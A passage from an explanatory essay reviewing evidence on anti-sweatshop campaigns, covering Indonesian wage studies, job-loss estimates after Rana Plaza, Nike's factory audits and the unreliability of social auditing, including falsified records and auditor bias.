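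SILS has kept protesting, but on a modest scale. About two dozen students attended its rally against Nike at New York University in April 2025 (Washington Square News, 2025). SILS also supports workers from the former Violet Apparel factory in Cambodia, who say Nike should pay what they lost when it closed in 2020. Nike denies responsibility, and the dispute remains unresolved. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Nike ignores unpaid workers’ appeal on five year anniversary of factory closure* reported that those who had spoken up about the wage disputes in Nike's supply chain included 58 human rights groups and 70 Nike investors.

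The WRC has also taken on cases outside university clothing. *WRC secures $6m back pay for garment workers in Guatemala* (Singsit, June 2026) reported that the WRC had worked with a Target supplier to secure nearly $6 million for more than 750 workers, or about $8,000 each. That total is half what the WRC recovered at 19 university suppliers in the three years to 2024.

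## Whether the campaigns raised wages or cost jobs

In 2000, while students were pressing universities to join the Worker Rights Consortium, a group of economists called the Academic Consortium on International Trade wrote to university presidents. It warned that some of the campaigners' demands could lead to job losses and "worsen the collective welfare of the very workers in poor countries" they were supposed to help. In 2001, Scholars Against Sweatshop Labor circulated a letter supporting the campaigners. Mahmood and Powell (2024), who are critics of the campaigns, point out in *No Sweat?* that this group also consisted mostly of economists, so there were economists on both sides of the debate.

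Others made the same objection more bluntly. *Improving the Conditions of Workers?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2005) cites the Columbia University economist Jagdish Bhagwati and Nicholas Kristof, a New York Times columnist who argued that the world needed more sweatshops.

### The jobs objection

The objection begins with what a worker produces. Econlib's *In Defense of "Sweatshops"* gives the example of a Nicaraguan worker who brings in $2.50 an hour after the factory covers its other costs. If the factory had to pay her $2.51, it would lose a cent on every hour she worked and would lay her off. Safer equipment has the same effect because it also makes her more expensive to employ.

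But $2.50 is the most the factory would pay, and she may earn much less. If many factories compete for workers, they will bid wages up towards $2.50, leaving little room for a raise. If she has only one or two possible employers, she might be earning $1.50, and a campaign could win her another 50 cents without making her unprofitable to employ. Better pay could also make her more productive, for instance if she eats better or stays long enough to become skilled. Chau (2016), a theoretical study that Mahmood and Powell discuss, finds that eliminating sweatshop conditions raises unemployment but can also raise productivity.

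In an article for the Independent Institute, Powell argues that when labour in one country becomes more expensive relative to its productivity, business moves to other countries. The usual reply is that labour is too small a part of the price to matter. Nike said in 1998 that factory labour made up about 4% of the cost of a $90 shoe, or $3.60 at most, so doubling wages would add very little to what the shopper pays. But it might raise the factory's price by a much larger percentage, and brands compare factory prices when they decide where to place orders. A brand with high profit margins could afford the increase but doesn't have to pay it.

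Finally, the objection assumes that workers who lose these jobs will end up somewhere worse. Mahmood and Powell collected 62 cases from 2011 to 2019 in which newspapers called a factory a sweatshop and reported its wages. Assuming a 60-hour week, average pay in 12 of the 14 countries was more than $6.85 a day, adjusted for local prices. In the other two, Bangladesh and India, it was about $5.80 a day, but more than half the population there lived on less than $3.65 a day. As Mahmood and Powell partly acknowledge, this comparison is rather generous to the factories because it sets a worker's pay against income per person. A Bangladeshi worker supporting one child would have about $2.90 a day for each of them.

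An experiment in Ethiopia by the economists Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon casts some doubt on the assumption. Some people were offered factory jobs, while others got money and business advice. *The sweatshop dilemma* (Harford 2016) reports that the factory jobs were hazardous and badly paid, and that people tended to leave them quickly, though some used them to their advantage. People could also prosper outside the factories if they had finance and advice. So people may not want to keep these jobs even if they pay more than the alternatives.

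The number of jobs a campaign would eliminate depends on how far wages are below the ceiling and how easily buyers can move, so it has to be estimated from data.

### Wages in Indonesia

Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse, two economists in California, studied how the campaigns affected wages and jobs in Indonesia, where Jeff Ballinger had begun his campaign against Nike. They used the country's annual survey of manufacturers, which firms must complete by law and which covered about 13,000 firms in 1990. They compared wages and employment in 1990 and 1996, and went no further because the currency crisis of 1997 would have obscured any other effects.

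The main difficulty in measuring the campaigns' effect on wages was that the Indonesian government was raising the minimum wage at the same time. Between 1987 and 1995, American groups filed seven petitions asking the US government to withdraw Indonesia's tariff privileges because of labour rights violations, such as obstructing unions and restricting strikes. Wages were not among the complaints, but the Indonesian government found it easier to raise the minimum wage than to reform labour law more broadly, and higher pay also helped to calm strikers. The minimum wage doubled in real terms. Many firms ignored it, and by 1995 fewer than 40% of domestically owned firms paid their production workers an average wage above the minimum, compared with 70% of foreign-owned firms.

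Harrison and Scorse used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group exposed to something with the change over the same period in an unexposed group. Their figures for exporting factories show how the method works. The wages are annual averages for production workers, in 1996 dollars.

| Exporting factories | 1990 | 1996 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles, clothing and footwear | $623 | $886 | +$263 |
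| Other industries | $824 | $905 | +$81 |
| Difference | −$201 | −$19 | +$182 |

Exporters in textiles, clothing and footwear raised wages by $263, while other exporters, which faced no sweatshop campaign, raised them by $81, a difference of $182. The same calculation gives a smaller and less certain difference of $110 for foreign-owned factories. For domestically owned factories, which campaigners had mostly ignored, the difference is minus $24, so their workers gained nothing extra.

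The $182 still does not separate the effect of the campaigns from that of the minimum wage. Clothing and shoe exporters paid less than other exporters in 1990, so a rising minimum wage would have forced them to give bigger raises even without the campaigns. Harrison and Scorse therefore also made a comparison within the clothing, textile and shoe industries. They compared foreign-owned and exporting factories in districts where suppliers of Nike, Reebok, Adidas and similar brands had attracted press attention with those in other districts, controlling for other influences on wages. Real wages rose by an additional 20 to 25% in the targeted districts. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse 2004), an earlier version of the research, compared these industries with other foreign-owned and exporting ones and put the extra increase at 10 to 20%.

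The 50% rise in real wages sometimes credited to the campaigns includes the effect of the minimum wage. In the 2004 paper, the higher minimum raised real wages by about 25%, and the campaigns added another 20% on top of that, which gives 50%. The 2005 article's conclusion puts the minimum wage effect at 35%, so that estimate is less settled. The final version, *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse 2010), again found that the campaigns led to large real wage increases in the targeted firms. An increase of 10 to 25% seems a fair summary of the campaigns' own effect.

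Two other details suggest that the campaigns raised wages. Skilled workers' wages in the targeted factories did not rise in the same way, which makes a local boom a less likely explanation. Nike representatives in Indonesia also said that American public pressure had led the company to make its contractors improve pay, according to an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

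### Jobs, profits and closures

Harrison and Scorse found no significant loss of jobs from the campaigns. The average exporting factory in textiles, clothing and footwear grew from 404 production workers to 766, while the average exporter in other industries shrank from 400 to 297. Foreign-owned clothing and shoe factories grew too.

Higher wages may still have limited hiring. Demand was growing quickly, and the share of Indonesia's manufacturing output that was exported rose from about 17% to 32% in six years. In a boom, factories can hire more people but still fewer than they would have at lower wages. The 2010 article also found that the campaigns reduced investment and profits, and that smaller factories became more likely to close. In the 2004 version, growth at the surviving factories made up for the jobs lost in closures, but that did little for the workers who lost them.

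The minimum wage reduced employment. In their 2005 article, Harrison and Scorse put the loss at up to 10 percentage points. According to Mahmood and Powell, the estimates in the 2010 article range from 12 to 36%, depending on the method. Blattman's *Do anti-sweatshop campaigns reduce employment?* (2010) summarised the 2010 article's answer as "No," but a reader soon objected that the article's last page reported job losses from the minimum wage throughout manufacturing.

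How far the campaigns are to blame for those losses depends on how much they contributed to the higher minimum wage. If they helped bring it about, Harrison and Scorse's estimate for activism alone leaves out some of the job losses and wage gains the campaigns caused. Mahmood and Powell count higher minimum wages among the activists' demands, which is true in general. But the American petitions had asked for union rights, and the Indonesian government offered higher wages instead.

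### How far to trust the Indonesian results

A difference-in-differences estimate is reliable only if wages in the targeted factories would otherwise have changed in the same way as wages in the comparison factories. Harrison and Scorse controlled for productivity, technology, output and other differences, but they could not rule out every other explanation. For example, shoe factories crowded into the same district might have had to compete harder for workers even without a campaign.

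They also identified targeted factories by district, industry and ownership or exports, rather than from a list of Nike's contractors. Some of these factories probably made nothing for the brands in the news, which would tend to make the measured effect too small. Closures may have made it too large. Factories that closed during the period had not raised wages in the same way, and among foreign-owned factories, only those that operated throughout showed the extra increase.

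Mahmood and Powell report that Makioka (2021) re-examined the same data and found that employment in the targeted firms fell by 29.8%. He thought the targeted factories differed too much from Harrison and Scorse's comparison group, so he used a synthetic control, which is a mix of untargeted firms weighted to match the targeted firms before the campaign. The estimated effect is the difference between the two after the campaign begins.

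Makioka's estimate of an almost 30% job loss includes jobs lost because campaigns made firms comply with the minimum wage, while Harrison and Scorse, who found no significant loss, tried to separate out the effect of the minimum wage first. This probably explains some of the disagreement, though not necessarily all of it. Makioka's result makes it hard to keep calling Indonesia a "win-win," as Harrison and Scorse did in 2005. The evidence that the campaigns raised wages is stronger than the evidence that they didn't reduce employment.

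The data also end before slower effects would have appeared. Harrison and Scorse noted that Nike and other foreign firms were already shifting production to China, Vietnam and Cambodia. This shift was predictable, since Nike had left Japan and Korea when costs rose there.

### Bangladesh after 2013

The collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building in April 2013 led brands to sign two safety agreements covering Bangladeshi factories, and gave economists another chance to test the objection. The government also raised the minimum wage from 3,000 taka (about $38) a month to 5,300 taka (about $68) (The American Prospect, 2015). That 77% increase happened at almost the same time as the safety reforms, so their effects are difficult to separate.

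Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020), in *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, estimated the combined effect of the reforms using labour force surveys from 2003 to 2016. According to their VoxEU column, working conditions improved. Women's wages rose at first but fell in the longer run, and workers became less likely to have a formal contract. Factories may have paid for safer buildings partly by spending less on workers. A study that stopped a year or two after the collapse would have missed the fall in wages, which is a reason to be careful with the Indonesian results too.

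Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023), in *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, found that the response to the disaster left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment workers by 2017. They also used a synthetic control, so these are shortfalls against an estimate of what would otherwise have happened, not declines from earlier levels. If the industry had about 4 million workers, a 28.3% shortfall means it would otherwise have had about 5.6 million.

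Those 1.6 million missing jobs are a serious loss if the estimate is right. But the method attributes to the response the effects of anything unusual that happened in Bangladesh after 2013, including the higher minimum wage and the departure of any buyers who left simply because a building had collapsed. Grier and colleagues call the subject of their study "anti-sweatshop activism," which is narrower than what they measured. Powell (2025), in *The Rana Plaza Disaster and Its Aftermath*, uses the same method for the same period, so it adds little independent support. The employment estimate also doesn't measure how much a safer building is worth to the people who work in it.

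Mahmood and Powell also cite a 2022 study of Costa Rica by Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues. It comes closer to testing corporate codes because it examined standards that multinationals imposed on their suppliers. Employment at those suppliers fell substantially. In the study's model of the whole economy, some low-wage workers gained but most lost. Makioka's results and those from Bangladesh and Costa Rica suggest that the economists who wrote to university presidents in 2000 were right to worry about jobs, though the size of the losses is much less certain.

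### Why pay rose when audits found so little

The campaigns that raised pay in Indonesia asked for something much simpler than full compliance with a code, which helps explain why they succeeded when auditors elsewhere so often missed violations or failed to get them corrected. They concentrated on a few famous brands and one legal duty, paying the minimum wage, which anybody could check by comparing a pay slip with the law. Ballinger made his point in Harper's with a single pay slip. An auditor had to judge a factory against dozens of requirements, some of them much harder to check.

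The brands could also meet this demand cheaply. Pay in clothing and shoe factories was so low that it could rise by 40% and still be no higher than in other export industries.

Higher pay did not mean that the factories had become decent places to work. Harrison and Scorse measured wages and could not tell from their data whether workers were free to refuse overtime or join a union. Ballinger's later evidence of forced overtime is consistent with their results.

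The campaigns also benefited from a legal minimum wage that was rising quickly. Most brands' codes required little more than the legal minimum, so they did little for workers where that minimum fell behind prices. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, found that between 2001 and 2011, when codes and audits had become routine, garment workers' real wages fell by 19% in Cambodia, 24% in the Dominican Republic and 29% in Mexico.

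## What Nike's own factory audits showed

By the mid-2000s, Nike had 90 compliance staff in 21 countries and had spent millions of dollars improving its suppliers' factories. Researchers at MIT used its records of inspections at more than 800 suppliers to find out whether conditions had improved, although Nike doubted that audit results were a useful measure of progress.

Locke and colleagues set out their results in detail in the 2006 working paper. Their article the following year, which used data from 1998 to 2005, also concluded that monitoring alone had achieved only limited results.

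### The M-Audit and the compliance rating

Nike introduced the M-Audit, short for management audit, in summer 2002. After the scandals over outside auditors, Nike gave the work to its own compliance specialists. They gave each factory advance notice and spent about 48 hours on the audit over several days. They checked more than 80 items on hiring, pay, treatment of workers and communication between workers and managers. Each item had a weight, and a factory that complied fully with Nike's code would score 100.

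The compliance rating was a grade from A to D, which Nike had used since June 2001. A local compliance manager chose the grade after considering everything Nike knew about the factory, including the M-Audit, the Fair Labor Association's inspections, ordinary visits, and a one-day check called SHAPE that Nike's production staff usually did. Nike's buyers saw the grade next to the factory's marks for quality, price and delivery.

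| Grade | Problems outstanding | Required corrections overdue |
|---|---|---|
| A | No more than five minor ones | Up to 20% |
| B | More than five, all minor | Up to 30% |
| C | At least one such as a working week of 60 to 72 hours, verbal abuse, or no day off in seven | Or more than 30% |
| D | At least one such as under-age workers, pay below the legal minimum, falsified records, or suppressing unions where they are legal | Or more than 40% |

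The M-Audit added up points, so a factory with good records could score well even if it forced people to work overtime. The letter grade depended on the worst problem, and one under-age worker was enough for a D. A factory could also lose a grade for missing deadlines to correct problems, even if working conditions had not changed.

### Scores went up and grades went down

The first M-Audits covered 575 factories, which scored an average of 65, with individual scores ranging from about 20 to 90. Factories in the Americas averaged 77, those in Europe, the Middle East and Africa 71, and those in Nike's two Asian regions 61 and 58. Locke and colleagues thought an average of 65 suggested that conditions were "not as terrible as one might fear." But it is hard to tell from the score how workers were treated, because it combines paperwork with abuse.

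Nike had audited 117 of these factories a second time, and their average score rose from 64 to 70. Five factories had a third audit and averaged 82, but five is too few to show a trend.

The compliance ratings went the other way. Locke and colleagues compared the first and last grades of 763 factories.

| Change in grade | Factories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Down three | 20 | 2.6% |
| Down two | 74 | 9.7% |
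| Down one | 181 | 23.7% |
| No change | 323 | 42.3% |
| Up one | 116 | 15.2% |
| Up two | 42 | 5.5% |
| Up three | 7 | 0.9% |

Grades fell at 275 factories (36%), stayed the same at 323 (42%) and rose at 165 (22%). The average factory lost about a fifth of a grade. Random grading errors would produce roughly as many rises as falls, so something else must explain why falls were so much more common.

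Locke and colleagues summarised this by saying that conditions had stayed the same or worsened at almost 80% of suppliers. The exact figure is 78%, but it sounds worse than it is because it includes factories that kept an A or a B, and B was the grade Nike gave more than half the time. The 36% of suppliers whose grades fell is the more worrying figure.

### Why the two measures disagreed

Nike's compliance staff told the researchers that the M-Audit relied heavily on documents, while the rating reflected a local manager's judgement of how seriously the factory took the code. This difference explains how a factory could do well on one and badly on the other, but not why M-Audit scores rose while ratings fell.

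Locke and colleagues' other suggestion does explain that. Factories knew when the M-Audit was coming, so they could learn to put their records in order and coach their workers. Nike's local staff, who also saw the factory at other times, weren't fooled. Compliance managers in the field and at headquarters described this happening. The explanation is plausible, though managers who hand out grades are likely to believe they are hard to fool.

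However, average scores on first M-Audits were also rising, from 63.8 in 2002 to 67.3 in 2004. After adjusting for differences between the factories, Locke and colleagues put the increase at 5.6 points, although the estimate is imprecise. That is almost as much as the 6 points that re-audited factories gained. Suppliers may have heard from each other what the auditors looked for, Nike may have been choosing better suppliers, or conditions may have been improving generally. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the re-audited factories' whole gain to their first audit.

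The fall in grades may be partly due to stricter grading. Counting an A as 4 and a D as 1, the average grade was 2.99 in 2001 and 2.95 in 2002, then dropped to 2.55 in 2003 and barely changed in 2004. It seems unlikely that hundreds of factories in dozens of countries got worse in the same year and then stopped. Nike also carried out 351 of the 575 first M-Audits in 2003. An inspection lasting several days would have uncovered problems that a one-day check had missed, and the local manager would have had to lower the grade even if the workers were no worse off than before.

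Locke and colleagues point out that Nike rated different factories in different years and may have focused on the bad ones. This could affect the yearly averages, but not the table, which follows the same 763 factories throughout.

They also checked whether the 117 factories with a second M-Audit were typical. The first scores of these factories were almost the same as the other factories' scores. But Nike was much more likely to re-audit its "strategic partners," the suppliers it wanted to keep for the long term. It was also more likely to re-audit factories in countries with weak legal systems. Strategic partners tended to score higher and factories in those countries lower, so Locke and colleagues concluded that the two biases roughly cancelled out. Even if they did in the starting scores, they may not have in the rate of improvement. A supplier that expects years of orders from Nike has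 more reason to fix its problems, so the 117 may have improved more than a random sample would have.

Both the rise in scores and the fall in grades therefore probably overstate how much conditions changed. Comparing both measures at the same 117 factories would have helped. The data also lack a comparison group of suppliers that Nike did not monitor, so they can't rule out that conditions would have been worse without audits, but they make it hard to believe that the audits produced large improvements.

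### Which factories scored higher

Because scores varied so much between factories under the same code, Locke and colleagues looked for characteristics that were associated with high scores. They used regression, which estimates how the score varies with one characteristic while holding the others constant. They included only each factory's first M-Audit, so that earlier M-Audits would not affect the results.

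Factories scored higher in countries with a stronger rule of law. Each 10 points on a 100-point international ranking was associated with about 2 more points on the M-Audit, and the ranking alone accounted for 9% of the variation in scores. Differences between regions explained part of this link, but a smaller effect remained after allowing for them. The ranking covers crime, courts and the enforcement of contracts, so the link is only indirect evidence that labour inspectors make a difference.

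Larger factories scored lower, although some scholars had expected big, modern firms to have better personnel departments. Locke and colleagues suggest that small factories are easier to control. But when they also allowed for region, the effect of size shrank by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant, so large factories may have scored lower mainly because of where they were. Foreign-owned factories did no better or worse than locally owned ones.

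Shoe factories scored about 12 points higher than equipment factories with similar characteristics, while clothing factories scored no differently from equipment factories. Nike had more influence over its shoe suppliers, which might explain the gap. Its critics had also concentrated on shoes, and several of the promises Phil Knight made in 1998 were mainly about shoes.

Other results fit less well with the idea that a brand's influence improves conditions. A factory working entirely for Nike scored about 9 points lower than a similar factory that did almost nothing for Nike, or 4 to 5 points lower after allowing for region. Locke and colleagues, who had expected the opposite, suggest that inspections by several brands may reinforce each other, and compliance managers confirmed that they shared information informally. Other brands may also have avoided factories with bad conditions, leaving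 Nike as the main customer.

Factories that Nike's staff visited more often had higher scores, by about half a point per visit. The relationship held when Locke and colleagues excluded visits by compliance staff, so they concluded that extra labour inspections were not the reason. Some factories were working with Nike's production experts to improve quality and efficiency. This could have reduced overtime by making work easier to plan, and it could have left more money for wages. If this explanation is right, it is useful, because Nike had about 1,000 production specialists, eleven times as many as its compliance staff.

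But visits may not have caused the higher scores, because Nike's production staff may have spent more time at factories that were already well run. It is also unclear what the visits were, since the regression table labels them SHAPE visits, and SHAPE was itself an inspection. Locke and colleagues acknowledged that they needed further analysis to establish causes. Even their fullest model left more than 60% of the variation in scores unexplained.

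### Two T-shirt factories in Mexico

In *Beyond Corporate Codes of Conduct*, Locke and Romis (2006) looked more closely at two Mexican factories that made T-shirts for Nike and other brands. They call the factories Plant A and Plant B. The same Nike specialists audited both and gave them almost identical M-Audit scores, 87 and 86, but Plant A's compliance rating was a B and Plant B's was a D.

Plant A had lost points for lacking proper documents on its discrimination and harassment policies. Plant B's records were perfect, but it had excessive overtime and supervisors who yelled at workers. Overtime was voluntary at Plant A, while supervisors at Plant B chose who would stay late, and several workers there said they worked more than 60 hours a week. Both factories had suggestion boxes, but Plant B's managers posted the suggestions on the shop floor with the names of the workers who wrote them.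 A checklist that recorded only whether a factory had a suggestion box would miss this difference.

Locke and Romis report that workers at Plant A earned an average of $86 a week, while those at Plant B earned $67.80, or 21% less.

Locke and Romis attribute the contrast mainly to how the factories organised work. Plant A had introduced lean manufacturing, a set of methods from the Japanese car industry. Teams of six made whole shirts, swapped jobs, checked their own quality and agreed each day's target with a supervisor. Plant B gave each worker one narrow task and paid individual bonuses for speed. Workers averaged 150 shirts a day at Plant A and 80 at Plant B, so labour cost 11 cents a shirt at Plant A and 18 cents at Plant B, even though Plant A paid higher wages.

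Plant A had also spent 25 days training each worker in the new methods. Its managers did not want to lose these workers to the factories next door, so they had a reason to treat them well.

The two factories were not a close match, however. Plant B had 1,100 workers to Plant A's 487, and did half its work for Nike, compared with 10% at Plant A. Plant B belonged to a Taiwanese group and was 2,000 km from Nike's regional office, while Plant A was Mexican-owned and 50 km away. Plant B was also the only garment factory in its area, so its workers had few other places to work.

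Locke and Romis accept that the local labour market may matter, but they also visited a Los Angeles factory with the same owner as Plant B. That factory had many competitors for workers, and its managers treated people much as Plant B's did. This is evidence against the labour market explanation, but it also suggests that the owner's attitude may matter more than the production method. An owner who already respected workers might have been more willing to try lean manufacturing. Locke and Romis warn that lean production does not automatically improve conditions.

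Plant A's history is perhaps more persuasive than the comparison with Plant B. Under its previous system, Plant A's workers each made 120 shirts a day and earned about $68 a week, almost exactly what Plant B paid. After Plant A changed its system, output per worker rose by 25% and pay by 26%.

The case also supports the explanation that the M-Audit and the rating measured different things, because here the rating was closer to what workers described. But because the rating was based on judgement, a manager who was friendly with Nike's staff could get a better grade than the plant deserved. Nike's staff often went out to dinner or played golf with Plant A's managers, while they dealt with Plant B mostly by phone and email. Plant A probably did deserve its better grade.

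### Lean manufacturing in more than 300 factories

Nike started promoting lean manufacturing among its clothing suppliers in the mid-2000s, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Improve Working Conditions in the Developing World*. This let researchers test the idea on far more than two factories. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke, 2015) followed over 300 factories in eleven developing countries. It compared factories that adopted lean manufacturing with others using difference-in-differences, the method Harrison and Scorse had used for Indonesian wages.

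Adopting lean manufacturing was associated with a fall of 15 percentage points in non-compliance with labour standards, mainly those on wages and working hours. MIT Sloan's *Not just the bottom line* reported this as a 15% reduction, which makes it sound smaller. If 40% of factories had been breaking the rules, for example, a fall of 15 percentage points would leave 25%, a reduction of more than a third.

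The study found no effect of lean manufacturing on health and safety. If lean manufacturing simply made managers better organised, they should have got better at keeping fire exits clear as well as at paying people properly. Distelhorst and colleagues therefore think that it changed relations between managers and workers instead. That fits Plant A, where managers had a reason to keep the people they had trained. But better scheduling could also reduce overtime without making a factory safer, even if managers felt no differently about their workers.

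This is better evidence than the correlation between visits and M-Audit scores, because it comes from following factories over time and comparing them with others. However, suppliers that agreed to reorganise production for Nike may have been more ambitious than the others and might have improved anyway.

### Help from the brand and enforcement by the state

Locke and his co-authors wanted companies to keep monitoring, but they also wanted brands to give suppliers technical help and governments to take over more of the inspecting. In 2006 Locke and colleagues wrote that inspections should be done with the authorities in developing countries, and increasingly by them, so that these governments could gain the capacity to enforce their own laws. *Beyond corporate codes of conduct*, a 2007 article by Locke, Kochan and colleagues in the International Labour Review, also discussed codes as one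 part of a wider set of institutions and policies.

Locke and colleagues' favourite precedent was how American companies had handled workplace safety and job discrimination. The companies first responded to pressure by setting up compliance programmes, which had limited results, and later made both subjects part of ordinary management. Locke and colleagues expected labour standards in supply chains to follow the same path. But the American companies were answering to federal agencies backed by laws against unsafe workplaces and discrimination. A supplier in a country with few labour inspectors faces much less pressure to change, so the precedent is a better argument for government enforcement than for relying on brands.

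Technical help also depends on the supplier's cooperation. Locke and Romis admitted that some suppliers would refuse it even with the right incentives, and suggested that brands could then move their orders to more cooperative factories. Plant B's head of operations said that if he could no longer cut labour costs, "we will move back to Asia."

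## Audit reliability and results at other companies

Nike's M-Audit scores may have risen because suppliers were treating workers better, or because they were getting better at passing audits. Records from other companies and from auditing firms make it easier to tell these explanations apart and to see whether factories improve after an auditor finds violations.

### Forged records and rehearsed answers

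A common way to deceive an auditor is to keep two sets of books. The factory pays its workers from the real payroll and shows the auditor a false one with shorter hours. Suppose a worker earns $90 for a 75-hour week, or $1.20 an hour, in a country where the legal minimum is $1.50. If the second set of time cards says she worked 60 hours, the same $90 comes to $1.50 an hour. Leaving aside the higher rate that overtime usually requires, the factory can hide both the long hours and the low pay by changing only the number of hours.

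When a factory falsifies its records, its workers' answers to auditors have to match them. Human Rights Watch lists coaching workers, keeping double books, faking records and hiding child workers as ways factories deceive auditors, and warns that announcing an audit in advance makes such deception more likely. In China, consultants have sold factories help with falsifying records and coaching workers.

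Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) describes investigations in India, Myanmar and Malaysia. Workers at almost every site in India and Myanmar said that managers hid adolescent workers during audits or told them to stay away. At some Malaysian factories, employers or recruiters tried to conceal the fees that workers had paid to get their jobs.

A Financial Times report, reposted by China Digital Times, cited guesses by people in the trade that more than half of audited factories in China had falsified at least some records. Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour relations professor at Cornell University, later obtained data on tens of thousands of audits. The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working* reports that more than half of 31,652 audits in China and India over seven years relied on false or unreliable information. AsiaGlobal Online cites his 2021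 study, which put the share at 45% for more than 40,000 audits in 12 countries.

The larger sample probably includes the smaller one. If so, no more than about a quarter of the audits in the other ten countries were unreliable, and the problem was much worse in China and India.

An audit can be unreliable without any forged records, so these figures don't mean that half the factories kept a second set of books. But the unreliable audits showed shorter working hours and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. A brand that averages all its audits together will therefore overestimate its suppliers' compliance.

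### The fire at Ali Enterprises

Fire safety ought to be easier to audit than wages, because an inspector can try the doors. On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people. Auditors had certified the factory to the SA8000 standard weeks before. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, note that locked emergency exits and barred windows, which clearly violated the standard, trapped some of the workers. Someone could have locked the exits after the audit, but it is hard to see how the auditors missed the bars on the windows.

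A Pakistani court concluded in 2020 that the fire was arson and sentenced two men to death. No auditor could have predicted the arson, but usable exits would have saved lives however the fire started.

A survivor and three bereaved relatives sued KiK, the German discount retailer that was the factory's main customer, in Dortmund. KiK agreed in 2016 to pay about $5 million in compensation. In January 2019 the court dismissed the lawsuit because the claimants had filed too late under Pakistani law, so it never decided whether KiK was responsible for safety at its supplier.

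Other inspections missed hazards too. ISHN's *Fatal flaws of foreign factory audits* describes an aluminium dust explosion that injured 59 people at an Apple supplier in Shanghai in December 2011, hours after an inspection. Aluminium dust had also exploded at another Apple supplier that May.

### How much depends on the auditor

Even honest auditors differ in what they report. Short and colleagues measured this using 16,795 audits that one of the world's largest auditing companies carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared different audits of the same factory, so that a team would not look strict because it had visited worse factories. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it is less likely to have sent its best auditors to the worst factories.

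The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| Best-trained member had taken seven more courses | About 1 more |
| All-female team instead of all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | Nearly 0.5 more |
| Factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
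| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more, not statistically significant |

Audit teams reported more violations as their longest-serving member gained experience, but each additional year added fewer, and the estimates imply a peak after about nine years. Short and colleagues suggest that experienced auditors spot more violations but also feel freer to leave minor ones unreported. Having a graduate degree made no detectable difference.

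Critics often say the central flaw in auditing is that factories pay for it. Type Investigations' *The Factory Oversight Industry Protects Profits, Not People* (2020), based on interviews with dozens of auditors, managers and workers in India, argues that this arrangement gives auditing firms little incentive to protect workers. Short and colleagues estimate that audits paid for by the factory report 8% fewer violations than other audits, a smaller difference than this criticism suggests.

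But the comparison misses part of the problem. An auditing firm also wants to keep the brands as clients, and some brands may not want bad news. Short and colleagues could count only the violations that auditors reported, so a forged time card that fooled every team would not affect their results. They also left out union rights, because auditors' interpretations of them varied by country.

An experiment with pollution audits in India provides stronger evidence on who should pay auditors. According to Harvard Business School, some plants chose and paid their own auditors, while others were assigned auditors at random, who were paid from a common pool. Short and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that auditors are more lenient with clients who pay them.

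Audits are also cheap. Human Rights Watch cites prices from $645 to $3,700, and a few hundred dollars does not pay for much of an investigation. It also cites evidence that brands made the factory pay in nearly half the cases. *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (Partners for Dignity & Rights, 2025) gives the social auditing industry's own estimate of its size as over $300 million. That is much more plausible than the union estimate of $80 billion repeated in *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016). That paper puts the number of audits at hundreds of thousands a year, and even 500,000 would cost less than $2 billion at the prices Human Rights Watch cites.

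Partners for Dignity & Rights, a campaign group, goes further than most critics. It argues that auditing firms fail to detect abuses and also actively undermine workers. Its evidence is three case studies, which can show that this happens but not how often.

Short and colleagues also found that auditors reported fewer violations each time a factory was audited again. Compared with the first audit, there were 0.9 fewer reported violations in the second, 2.2 fewer in the third and 2.8 fewer in the fourth. The decline could mean that factories were fixing their problems or that they were learning to hide them.

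### Practice-outcome decoupling

Early critics said that brands adopted codes and then did nothing. By the 2010s many brands were auditing factories, writing correction plans and employing large compliance departments, but violations persisted. Researchers call this practice-outcome decoupling, meaning that a company carries out its policy but doesn't get the intended result.

Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Field opacity and practice-outcome decoupling*, studied the gap between companies' labor practices and their outcomes at a global clothing supplier and a global home products retailer. They attribute the gap to opacity, the difficulty of seeing what happens in supply chains and what effect a brand's efforts have. A compliance department can count its audits much more easily than it can find out whether they made any difference to workers.

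Harvard Business School's *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling* reports that Chinese factories with better audit scores did not comply better on wages, hours, overtime pay and social security contributions. Factories that had supplied the brand for longer or sold it a larger share of their output did not comply better either. The result for audit scores is the most troubling, because brands use these scores to decide which suppliers to trust.

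Foreign-owned factories, larger factories and those in remote places had fewer violations. At Nike's suppliers, however, foreign ownership made no difference and larger factories scored slightly lower, so these patterns may not apply elsewhere. The study also compared factories that differed in many ways, so it is hard to be sure what effect an audit programme had.

### Gap's failing grade

*Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst 2020) uses Gap's records to make a better comparison. Gap gave the researchers access but did not fund the study, which covers 1,366 supplier factories in 33 countries from 2010 to 2019.

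Gap's auditors visited each factory about once a year for a day or two, examined documents and interviewed between 5 and 50 workers. They could record more than 700 kinds of violation. A formula deducted points for each violation they found, according to its severity and whether earlier audits had found it. Any factory below a fixed score failed.

The study uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. Suppose the pass mark is 70. A factory that scores 69 fails and one that scores 71 passes, though the only real difference between them may be a box left in front of an exit that morning. If factories that just fail do clearly better at their next audit than those that just pass, the failing grade is probably the reason.

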